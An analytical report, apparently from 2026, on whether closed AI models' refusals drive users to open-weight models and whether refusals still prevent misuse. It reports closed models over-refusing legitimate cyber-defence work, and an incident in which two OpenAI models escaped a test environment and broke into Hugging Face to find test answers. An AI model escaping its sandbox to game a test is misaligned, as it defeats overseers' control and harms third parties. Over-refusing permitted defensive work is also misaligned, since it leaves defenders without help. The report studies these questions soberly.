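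The events of June come close to a natural experiment, in which an outside change affects one group and researchers observe the results. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned the next day. Anthropic's other models remained available throughout.

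The order cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* traces the alarm to worries about Chinese access to Mythos and a call from the chief executive of Amazon, which had found the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added new guardrails.

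OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced similar concerns. On 26 June the company released it to about 20 companies, all of which the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026) quotes OpenAI's softer wording, that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. On 8 July, the day before the general release, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official had denied that OpenAI needed permission.

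The biggest recorded shift to open-weight models on Vercel's gateway came in May, when DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1% to 17% after its V4 models arrived there. DeepSeek gained another five or six percentage points in June. If loss of access were driving users to open-weight models, the biggest shift should have come after 12 June. Anthropic's share of tokens was 32% in both months. Its share of spending fell from 65% to 61%, but total spending grew so fast that the amount going to Anthropic still rose by about a fifth.

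Fable 5 had little time to build a following. In its first four days, customers sent it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. When it came back in July, its daily volume returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. The original teams may still have returned. If, for example, 100 teams had tried Fable 5 in June and 1,000 used it in July, nine in ten of the July teams would be new even if all of the original 100 had come back. Teams that did not return may have settled on Opus 4.8.

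Some figures do fit the view that the withdrawal had an effect. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 became available on the gateway on 16 June, and its daily volume grew about fiftyfold by the end of the month. On OpenRouter, Chinese models briefly accounted for 63% of US companies' tokens in the first week of July, when GPT-5.6 was still restricted. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technologist, called the episode a "shot across the bow" for companies that depended on a single developer.

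GLM-5.2 was a strong new model at about a fifth of Opus 4.8's price, and it would have attracted customers whenever it was released. Digital Today reported that several American companies were also moving away from flat-rate subscriptions around this time. This gave heavy users another reason to look for cheaper models. The American share on OpenRouter had been falling since January, and open-weight models kept gaining after Fable 5 returned. Their share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 28.4% on 24 June to 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). A lasting loss of trust could explain that rise, but so could low prices and the launch of Kimi K3.

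Vercel could separate these explanations by comparing teams that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with similar teams that did not, and measuring how much work each group sent to open-weight models over the following weeks. Both groups would have seen the same prices and the launch of GLM-5.2, so a difference between them would suggest that the withdrawal was the cause. Outsiders cannot make this comparison from Vercel's published monthly totals.

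Even a clear result would be weak evidence of how ordinary refusals affect users' choices. The government's order removed a model entirely, while a refusal blocks only certain requests, and the order also made American supply look unpredictable. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* (Ferren) notes that before the order, critics had already attacked Fable 5 for refusing cybersecurity questions, and that on 11 June Anthropic apologised for silently limiting answers to users it suspected of trying to copy the model. Any customers who left that week could have been reacting to the order or to these restrictions.

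The order also gave developers a reason to strengthen their safeguards. Anthropic could not sell its best model for 18 days because officials thought its safeguards were too weak, which is a much larger interruption than a blocked request.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

In an earlier case of a government cutting off access to a popular model, Italian authorities blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023 over privacy concerns. Users in neighbouring countries kept access, so researchers had a comparison group, which the American episode lacks.

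Kreitmeir and Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that Italian developers' output recovered relatively quickly after Italy banned ChatGPT. To learn how people had adapted, they compared measures such as the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, with estimates of what would have happened without the ban, based on other countries' data. The number of Italians connecting to Tor through bridges, which are unlisted entry points, rose significantly on the first working day after the ban and stayed high, while ordinary Tor connections rose only slightly.

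*Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that the ChatGPT ban reduced Italian developers' productivity by 8.7% immediately after it began. Google searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose during the ban and fell back when it ended. The search figures cover all internet users, and some people who searched for a VPN may not have used one. If many developers did get round the ban, the effect of losing ChatGPT was larger than 8.7%, because the estimate counts developers who still had access as banned.

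Part of the recovery may have come from users switching to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology. Copilot remained available in Italy, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Neither workaround involved a rival developer's open-weight model, but in early 2023 those models were much weaker than ChatGPT.

Users who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 could not get it back with a VPN, because Anthropic had switched it off everywhere. But replacing it was much easier than replacing ChatGPT had been in 2023, since a customer of Vercel's gateway could move to Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2 by changing one line of code.

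## Do refusals by closed models drive legitimate users to open ones?

Refusals have led some legitimate users to turn to open-weight models, at least for the refused task. The best-documented case is Hugging Face's investigation of an attack on its own systems in July 2026. It is much less clear whether users also stop using the closed service after a refusal, because researchers have mostly measured how users rate refusals or what they do in the next minute.

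### The Hugging Face incident

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the attacker used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the company's automatic dataset processing and run code on a Hugging Face machine. The attacker then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. An AI agent system carried out the whole attack without human direction.

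Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring detected the break-in. Its responders then used AI agents to work through a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the usual days.

The team first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack material, including commands and exploit code. Hugging Face says the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in it within Hugging Face's environment.

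Hugging Face advised other defenders to vet a capable model they can run themselves, and to do so before an incident. It also wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing its feedback with the providers.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, went further. He said that the guardrails in this case had impaired defensive security and that American models should not have limits on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (Forlini 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). In the letter *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, called the incident a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. But he accepted that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts.

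On 21 July OpenAI announced that the attacker had been two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. They had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). The incident is therefore not evidence about which models criminals choose.

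### What one incident can establish

The first two steps of the popular argument happened at Hugging Face, where a legitimate request was blocked and a switch to an open-weight model followed, but a single case cannot show how often this happens.

Hugging Face is also an unusual victim. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Few companies have the hardware and staff to start running such a large model during an attack. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed restrictions on them. He told Forlini that defenders cannot risk having their account flagged during an incident. The worry is reasonable, but the disclosure mentions only blocked requests and no flagged account.

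The closed providers may have lost only this job and kept the company as a customer, since it went to closed models first and reported using GLM-5.2 for the forensic work. Privacy cannot have been the original reason for switching, because the team had been willing to send the log to outside companies.

The case also does not show that Hugging Face needed a Chinese model. Sherman argues that a US ban on Chinese models would have stopped an American company from defending its own networks. This is true only if no American open-weight model could have analysed the log, and Hugging Face does not report trying one.

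Verified access might have prevented the problem, but only if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand and the approval covered live attack code. Hugging Face does not say whether it had such access or had asked for it. A responder who applies during an attack has to wait for approval while the attacker keeps working, so Hugging Face's advice to prepare a model in advance also applies to registering with a closed provider. However, registration would not have kept the credentials inside the company, and some security teams will want their own model for that reason alone.

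### The claim about 15 bugs

Two days after the disclosure, a software developer known as calle made a similar complaint on X. The post described a report full of security problems in software calle was working on. According to the post, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and Anthropic's Fable both refused to fix them, but Kimi K3 fixed them all. King of Computer Media's *U.S. developers say that Codex and Fable refused to fix security vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes the post and reports that the work took about ten hours.

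The figure of 15 "critical" bugs appears in Sacks's comment on the quoted post, which gives no number. SiliconANGLE describes the figure as a developer's claim, not a benchmark result, and adds that the developer put the cost at $250. Neither outlet reports that anyone else checked the fixes. To check the claim, an outsider would need the original bug report, the exact requests that the American models refused, and the repaired code, since a model's output can wrongly describe a flaw as fixed.

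People cited the episode as a success for open models, but Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3's weights, so calle almost certainly used the model through a hosted service. calle had moved from two closed services to another service with looser rules, and a closed American competitor with a better classifier could have won the same work.

*Bitcoin Red Team Update*, which calle published later, describes a security review of 501 open-source Bitcoin projects by 25 developers. The group had spent more than $58,000 on AI, 74% of it on Moonshot's Kimi K3. It had also started using OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber models, which calle said were producing "incredible results". These figures are calle's own. If they are right, calle, who wrote the best-known complaint about American refusals, became a customer of both American companies again while still spending most of the money on Kimi K3.

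Ng describes a similar experience in a second letter, *Open models, open harnesses, open security*. When his team reviewed the security of its own open-source project, OpenWorker, Claude Code with Fable 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol both refused. One stopped early, and the other tried to hand the work to a less capable model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which it ran in OpenWorker, so the letter also promotes the team's product.

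### How often closed models refuse defenders

Stories like these overstate the problem, since people rarely post about requests that a model answered. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refused 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests or gave vague or evasive answers to them.

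Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The gap between the two closed models was more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and Llama. A defender could therefore have avoided many of Claude's refusals by switching to GPT-4o, which is also closed.

The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but no requests to analyse logs. Hugging Face's responders were also analysing logs, but they probably got a different result because their log was full of working attack code, while a student's request about a log may contain nothing alarming. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of other requests.

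Telling the model that the work was authorised did not help. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the rest. Students may have mentioned it more often when a task was sensitive, which would explain some of the difference. Campbell and colleagues therefore rewrote those requests to leave out the authorisation, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models learn to associate such statements with attacks because attackers make them too. Verified access avoids this problem because the developer checks the customer outside the conversation.

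These rates are upper bounds because they come from a program that searched the answers for typical refusal phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, it flagged 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. The models date from 2024, and the newer ones that blocked Hugging Face and calle may be stricter or more accurate.

Even a modest refusal rate can disrupt a day's work. If a model refuses 12.2% of requests, each independently, a defender who makes ten requests has a 73% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.878^10 ≈ 0.73). In practice refusals cluster on certain tasks, so some defenders encounter them often and others rarely. Campbell and colleagues did not track what the students did after a refusal. They note that a person can rephrase a refused question, whereas an AI agent working alone may fail and leave the system exposed.

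### Disliking a refusal and leaving the service

The largest set of user reactions comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. He trained a classifier to separate ethical refusals from technical ones, such as when a model has no access to current prices. The classifier labelled 88% of test answers correctly.

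| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

A refusal on ethical grounds won only 4% of the time against a normal answer. Answers with an ethical disclaimer won about as often as normal ones, so users did not seem to mind the moral warning itself. They were more forgiving of refusals when the request was plainly sensitive, or when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked.

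However, voting against a refusal takes little effort, since the alternative answer is already on the screen. To switch models after a refusal, a user of an ordinary chatbot has to find another one, perhaps pay for it, and give up whatever the first one does well. Pasch shows that people dislike refusals, but his data do not cover whether they switch models as a result.

Two experiments on satisfaction have the same limit, but they suggest that users who dislike refusals may stay because they can dislike one answer and still be satisfied with the product. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants rated refusals even lower than hallucinations (false answers presented as fact), but seeing refusals did not significantly change how they rated the other answers. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised the average rating of refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. Participants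 who saw these rare, explained refusals were only slightly less satisfied across all answers than those who saw no refusals (3.21 against 3.38).

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Let Them Down Easy!* that participants reacted worst to flat refusals and least negatively to partial help. Their stated willingness to use the system again closely tracked their satisfaction, which gives developers some reason to worry about losing users. But survey answers about future use are a weak predictor of cancelled subscriptions. Whether participants considered a response ethically appropriate depended mainly on what the model did, and hardly at all on whether the user's intentions were good.

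Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, comes closer to measuring behaviour. A model's answers are partly random, so the same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer it. Kireyev searched two public collections of real conversations for near-identical requests where one was refused and the other answered, then checked whether the user sent another message. Because chance largely decides who gets the refusal, the difference in how often the two groups continued is a fair estimate of the refusal's effect.

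He had enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a group of conversations. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. In the other six, he found no clear effect. The largest drop, 17.4 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and two later versions showed drops of 13.4 and 9.8 points.

Simple comparisons can greatly exaggerate how much refusals drive users away. Users of Koala-13B, an early chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. When Kireyev compared similar requests, the gap shrank to 3 points and was no longer clearly different from zero. People who make risky requests tend to stop early whatever the model does. A company that looked only at its raw logs could blame its safeguards for departures that would have happened anyway.

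Some users stay on the service after a refusal and keep trying, though the developer may not want to keep them. In one group of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

Kireyev measures only whether a conversation continues, and someone who abandons it may open a new one with the same model a minute later. The conversations also come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, and he warns against applying the figures to consumer products. On lasting departures, he cites Li and colleagues' 2020 study of a banking chatbot, in which about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress. Those failures were not necessarily refusals, and some of the customers would have left anyway.

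*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from the same arena to estimate how moderation affects market shares. It finds that strict moderation by closed models lets weaker open ones compete for risky requests, although closed models keep the larger share overall. This supports the idea that refusals move some demand towards open models. However, the market shares are modelled from votes, which don't reflect the effort and expense of switching. "Risky" requests also include harmful ones, so the result doesn't measure how many legitimate users switch.

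A marketplace such as OpenRouter could measure the displacement rate directly by recording how often customers resend a refused request to a different model. Researchers cannot calculate this rate from votes or single conversations.

### Who is most likely to move

Incident responders have the strongest reasons to switch to open models. They handle real attack code, they cannot wait, and they often hold data they would prefer not to send outside their organization. But an incident lasts days or weeks, and a security team may go back to its usual models afterwards.

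Security researchers run into refusals year-round, so they are more likely to switch to open models for good. Developers can win many of them back by offering verified access, as calle's group suggests. Academics who study attack techniques are harder to win back because they have trouble getting that access.

There is much less evidence about biologists. Campbell and colleagues tested only cybersecurity, while Pasch and Kireyev pooled requests on all subjects. Biologists also have less reason to assume an open-weight model will be an adequate replacement, because the evidence that these models are close to the frontier comes mostly from coding, hacking and general benchmarks.

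People who build and adapt models often need the weights themselves, which closed services don't provide. Refusals may be another reason they use open models, but probably not the main one.

Companies that run role-play, companion or customer-service apps could matter more than any of these professions. Kireyev points out that they receive many sensitive requests and use the underlying model through an API whose refusals they cannot adjust. If such a company changes models, all its users move with it, most of them without having decided to.

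The affected groups probably account for a small share of requests. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of the answers in Pasch's data, and that figure includes refusals of requests that a model ought to refuse. If ordinary use is similar, wrongly refused professional requests are an even smaller share. The affected groups' share of revenue could be considerably larger. The 25 developers in calle's group are too few to make a noticeable difference to any AI company's user numbers, but after 108 hours of work they had spent an average of more than $2,300 each.

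## Does a closed model's refusal still prevent harm if an open model will do the task?

A refusal still prevents some harm if some of the people it stops give up, or if the open-weight model they turn to is worse at the task. The benefit is probably small for sexualised images of real people, because open-weight tools for making them are good and easy to use. It is larger for long cyberattacks, which open-weight models still fail at more often than the best closed models do. The number of misusers who switch models after a refusal is the least certain part, because the company whose model refused cannot see what they do next.

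### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as the extent to which they increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already make possible. "Marginal" here means "compared with the alternatives", not "small", as a reply to a reader on the website AI as Normal Technology explains.

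One framework for assessing the risk from open-weight models has six steps and has been tried out on software that finds security flaws automatically. First, the analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, that could be anyone from a lone hacker to a government. Second, the analyst describes the risk that exists without open-weight models, which was already considerable because attackers have used automated tools to look for flaws for many years. Third, the analyst lists the existing defences, such as paying outsiders to report flaws and layering protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.

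The fourth step is to determine what open-weight models add to those risks. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open-weight models to find software flaws automatically. The fifth step is to consider how easily defenders could respond, since they can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. The last step is to state the assumptions. The low estimate for this threat assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That estimate is now out of date because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can turn some flaws into working exploits, but the steps still apply.

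The same steps led to the opposite answer for sexualised images of real people. People had been able to make such images with photo-editing software for years, but open-weight image models let people with no special skill produce them, and users can fine-tune the models on pictures of a particular person. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so withdrawing them is not feasible.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. Tse and colleagues noted in late 2026 that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with what is already available.

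Kapoor and colleagues asked how much harm an open-weight release adds compared with a realistic alternative. The same kind of comparison can show how much harm a closed model's refusal prevents. Analysts shouldn't assume that every blocked attempt is a prevented crime or that every blocked person finds another tool.

### A simple formula

The following formula is an illustration and does not come from the literature:

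share of harm prevented = b × (1 − d × r)

Here b is the share of harmful attempts that the closed model blocks. People who eventually get round the safeguard count as not blocked. The displacement rate, d, is the share of blocked people who carry on with an open-weight model, and r is how effective that model is at the harmful task compared with the closed one. If r is 0.5, a misuser does half as much harm with the open-weight model, or succeeds half as often.

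The table uses invented values for 100 attempts, each of which would do one unit of harm if the closed model complied. The closed model blocks 90% of them in both cases (b = 0.9). The open-weight alternative is weak in the first case (d = 0.6, r = 0.5) and nearly as good as the closed model in the second (d = 0.9, r = 0.9).

| Of 100 harmful attempts | Weak alternative | Near-equal alternative |
|---|---|---|
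| Get past the closed model's safeguards | 10 | 10 |
| Blocked, and the person gives up | 36 | 9 |
| Blocked, and the person switches | 54 | 81 |
| Harm done with the open-weight model | 27 units | 73 units |
| Total harm | 37 units | 83 units |
| Share of harm prevented | 63% | 17% |

The same classifier, blocking the same requests, prevents almost four times as much harm when the open alternative is weak as when it is nearly as good as the closed model. Improving the classifier by raising b from 0.9 to 0.99 prevents another 6% of the harm in the first case, but only another 2% in the second. If the better classifier also blocks more legitimate requests, a developer facing the stronger alternative has much less reason to adopt it.

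A closed model's refusal still prevents most of the harm if few blocked people switch to an open-weight model, or if that model is much worse at the task. For example, if the open-weight model is 90% as good but only 30% of blocked people switch to it, 27% of the harm (0.9 × 0.3) still occurs and the refusal prevents the other 73%. The popular argument that restrictions prevent nothing therefore requires nearly everyone to switch and the open-weight model to be nearly as good.

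The formula uses averages, which can mislead when a few people cause much of the harm. Suppose that a tenth of misusers cause half of all the harm, and that the second column describes this group while the first describes everyone else. Averaging over people gives an estimate that the refusal prevents 58% of the harm, but weighting each group by the harm it does lowers the figure to 40%.

In some cases r could exceed 1. Someone who wants sexualised pictures of a particular person may get better results from an open-weight model fine-tuned for the purpose than from any closed service. A refusal that sends that person to the open model could then increase the harm. It also takes them off a service whose operator might have noticed and reported the activity.

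### How good is the substitute, and who can use it?

A short capability lag raises r because the open-weight model is almost as capable as the closed one. But the average lag of a few months is a poor guide to r on any particular task. In the earlier example of a 32-step attack, the model that was 95% reliable on each step would complete the whole attack only 37% as often as the one that was 98% reliable. If r is 0.37 and b and d are both 0.9, a refusal prevents about 60% of the harm even though nearly everyone switches.

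The value of r can also rise after a model's release. Tse and colleagues point out that other people can fine-tune the model and weaken its protections further, so a comparison made on release day does not settle how much harm will follow.

Several things could keep d low. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine when a company could relax a safeguard without increasing misuse because a rival's model is already available with weaker protections. Misusers would have to know that the rival's model can help them and be able to switch to it easily. Williams and colleagues consider both conditions questionable. A would-be terrorist might choose the best-known model and never learn that a less famous one is more dangerous.

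Cost and hardware are weaker barriers to misuse than they seem, because people can pay a hosting company for cheap access to an open model instead of buying expensive machines. The host may apply its own filters and keep records, however, so the barrier is highest for someone who wants both a very large model and complete privacy.

The third condition is that a misuser gains nothing from having both models. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold. Models have different strengths, so someone who already uses an open-weight model may do more harm by also using a closed one. The simple formula omits this added harm and so understates the value of the refusal.

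Accidents differ from deliberate misuse. If a chatbot gives a suicidal user dangerous advice, the user was probably not searching for a model that would do so and will not look for another if the first responds safely, so the displacement rate is close to zero. The harm grows with the number of people exposed to the unsafe model. Williams and colleagues make this point about bad health advice and encouragement of suicide. The existence of an open-weight model with poor safeguards is therefore a weak reason for a closed developer to relax its protections against accidents.

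### Which models do misusers choose?

The best-documented cases of misuse involve closed models, even where the attackers were Chinese and capable Chinese open-weight models were free. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described spying by a group the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to automate 80–90% of the work of breaking into computer systems. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

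*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score. It reports that the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Claude's safeguards had evidently not stopped the group in time, so b was low for this campaign. The group's choice of Claude Code suggests that the tool was worth the risk of being watched by an American company, at least in 2025.

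GTG-1002's choice of a closed model does not show what the displacement rate, d, is, because the group could still get what it wanted from that model. The rate depends on what such a group does after the closed model reliably refuses, and Anthropic cannot see that once it has banned the group's accounts.

Less skilled criminals also used closed services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI. A criminal like the ransomware seller would probably have more trouble than GTG-1002 setting up a large open-weight model, but not using one that someone else hosts.

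Anthropic's next long report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. Open-weight models had improved a good deal by then, but misusers still went to considerable trouble to reach Claude. Some bought access from unauthorised resellers or hid their location. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software send requests to a model. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole keys from the companies they broke into and used those keys in further attacks.

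An attacker with a stolen API key can use a closed model for free, and the misuse appears to come from the key's legitimate owner. Both advantages reduce the attacker's incentive to switch to an open-weight model. Stolen keys also make it easier to evade customer identity checks, although a classifier that examines each request still works.

One Russian-speaking criminal wanted a better model than any on general sale. After stealing keys from one AI company, the criminal attacked about thirty others in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The restriction on that model held against every attempt. The criminal evidently did not consider the free alternatives equivalent.

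Apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse Anthropic found involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the newer Fable or Mythos. The company attributes this at least partly to the newer models' safeguards. But misusers also had few chances to use those models, because Fable 5 was on general sale for little more than two months of the period and Mythos was never available to the public. Anyone Fable 5 did refuse could also have switched to an older Claude model without changing supplier or set-up, so for some misusers the nearest substitute for a well-protected model may be a less protected one from the same company.

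In one case, the report does describe what happened after a refusal. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user instead attributed the claims to anonymous sources. The refusal apparently reduced the harm, though the user could have taken the original request to another model without Anthropic knowing.

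The banned accounts also give some idea of which kinds of refused help are hardest to get from an open model. Two-thirds of the 832 accounts used Claude to write malware. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered, and these had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts. Open-weight models are close to the frontier on fairly short tasks, such as writing a piece of malware, but fall further behind on tasks with many steps, such as working through a live network. Refusals may therefore keep most of their value against the rarest and most dangerous users. The scores support this less strongly than they appear to, because Anthropic designed them and included the model's own contribution to the harm.

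Between March 2025 and March 2026, the share of these 832 accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Serious misusers had clearly not all switched to open-weight models by then. But the sample included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

All of this evidence has the same bias, because Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models precisely to avoid monitoring. Anthropic also selected its cases from the most notable and novel activity, which it says is not typical of misuse.

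Victims often cannot tell which model was used in an attack. When Hugging Face disclosed its July break-in, it did not know whether the attacker's model was open-weight or a closed one with its safeguards bypassed, and the answer came only from OpenAI. Investigators who seize a criminal's computers could see which models the person had tried and in what order. That would show whether people switch to an open model after a closed one refuses much better than any one developer's records.

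The evidence shows that misusers don't always go straight to the least restricted model, but it isn't enough to estimate d. The patient, well-funded groups that do the most damage are probably also the most able to switch once a closed service becomes hard to use.

### What is a few months' delay worth?

A closed model's refusal still has some effect until an open-weight model matches the closed one. Suppose, as in the table, that a refusal prevents 63% of the harm while the open-weight alternative is weak and 17% after it has caught up. Over the first year, the refusal prevents an average of about 32% of the harm if the lag is four months, and about 48% if it is eight. Another lag begins when a closed model with new abilities is released. Any lasting value from the delay depends on what defenders can do with it.

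In cybersecurity, defenders can often make good use of a delay of some months. A software company that learns of a flaw can fix it and send the update to every user. An attacker who later finds the same flaw cannot use it against anyone who has installed the update, so the delay can permanently prevent some attacks. This is part of the reasoning behind Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected defenders early access to its most capable cyber models. Guru and colleagues say the programme also lets Anthropic study a model's offensive abilities and design safeguards before wider release.

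Siddharth Yadav, a fellow at ORF Middle East, argues that restrictions have moved the frontier towards Chinese open-weight developers without curbing attacks. He also objects that the head start reaches too few people. Glasswing covers roughly 150 organisations by invitation, and a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta has no obvious way to join. He concludes that most countries should build their defences on open-weight models. His objection about access is strong for software that an organisation wrote or configured itself, because no one in the programme will check it. It is weaker for widely used software, because the hospital also benefits from a Glasswing member's repair if someone there installs it.

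Many software users do not install updates promptly, and much cybercrime does not depend on new flaws. None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's 2026 report needed an entirely novel technique. The attackers used AI to speed up familiar methods, such as phishing, using stolen passwords and exploiting out-of-date devices. One attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Months of early access to a tool for finding flaws would not have helped that company much. For such attacks, a closed model's refusal mainly postpones the harm until an open model can do the task.

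Biology is less favourable to defenders. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he feared that capable models might help attackers produce a pandemic virus quickly, while defending against one would take years even in the best case. He gave the American effort to produce Covid-19 vaccines as an example. No company can send everyone a vaccine overnight as it would a software update, and a four-month delay is too short to develop, test, manufacture and distribute one.

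The delay could still matter a great deal, because a successful biological attack might kill millions of people. If the chance of an attack were the same each month, a four-month delay would remove four months of that risk. But the full monthly risk would return afterwards unless governments had used the time to set up a defense that is quicker than a vaccine, such as screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences. In cybersecurity, defenders can fix many of the flaws one by one during the same four months.

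It is hard to judge how much open-weight models already weaken a closed model's refusal to help with biological tasks. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before its August 2025 release, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. If test scores translated directly into harm, r would have been close to 1.

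A written test does not measure whether a person can do the work in a laboratory. Closed models have also improved since August 2025, so the value of a refusal today depends on how today's open-weight models compare with them. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues suggested that information might not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, citing two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding it. Those studies tested much weaker models than today's. If the main obstacle is still practical skill, neither the refusal nor the open-weight alternative changes the risk much. If newer models do help with practical problems, a reliable refusal helps prevent harm for as long as open-weight models are worse at this, which may be only a few more months.

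### Does each release raise the baseline for the next?

Critics object that judging each release by its marginal risk can lead developers to approve a series of releases that together are unacceptably dangerous. Each new model looks only slightly more dangerous than those already available, and once released, it becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every release adds 10% to the existing risk, then after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times its original level.

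*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope and considers it most serious for open weights, because a company can withdraw a closed model but not published weights. Others have made the same criticism of OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, which the company partly justified by comparing it with existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says this approach relies on "a moving target" that the company sets without outside oversight.

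*Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a developer can pass any test of marginal risk by taking smaller steps. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total goes up by 10%. The post compares AI developers to a laboratory with poor security that might start a pandemic, and argues that learning of a second, equally careless laboratory would not make the first one's conduct acceptable.

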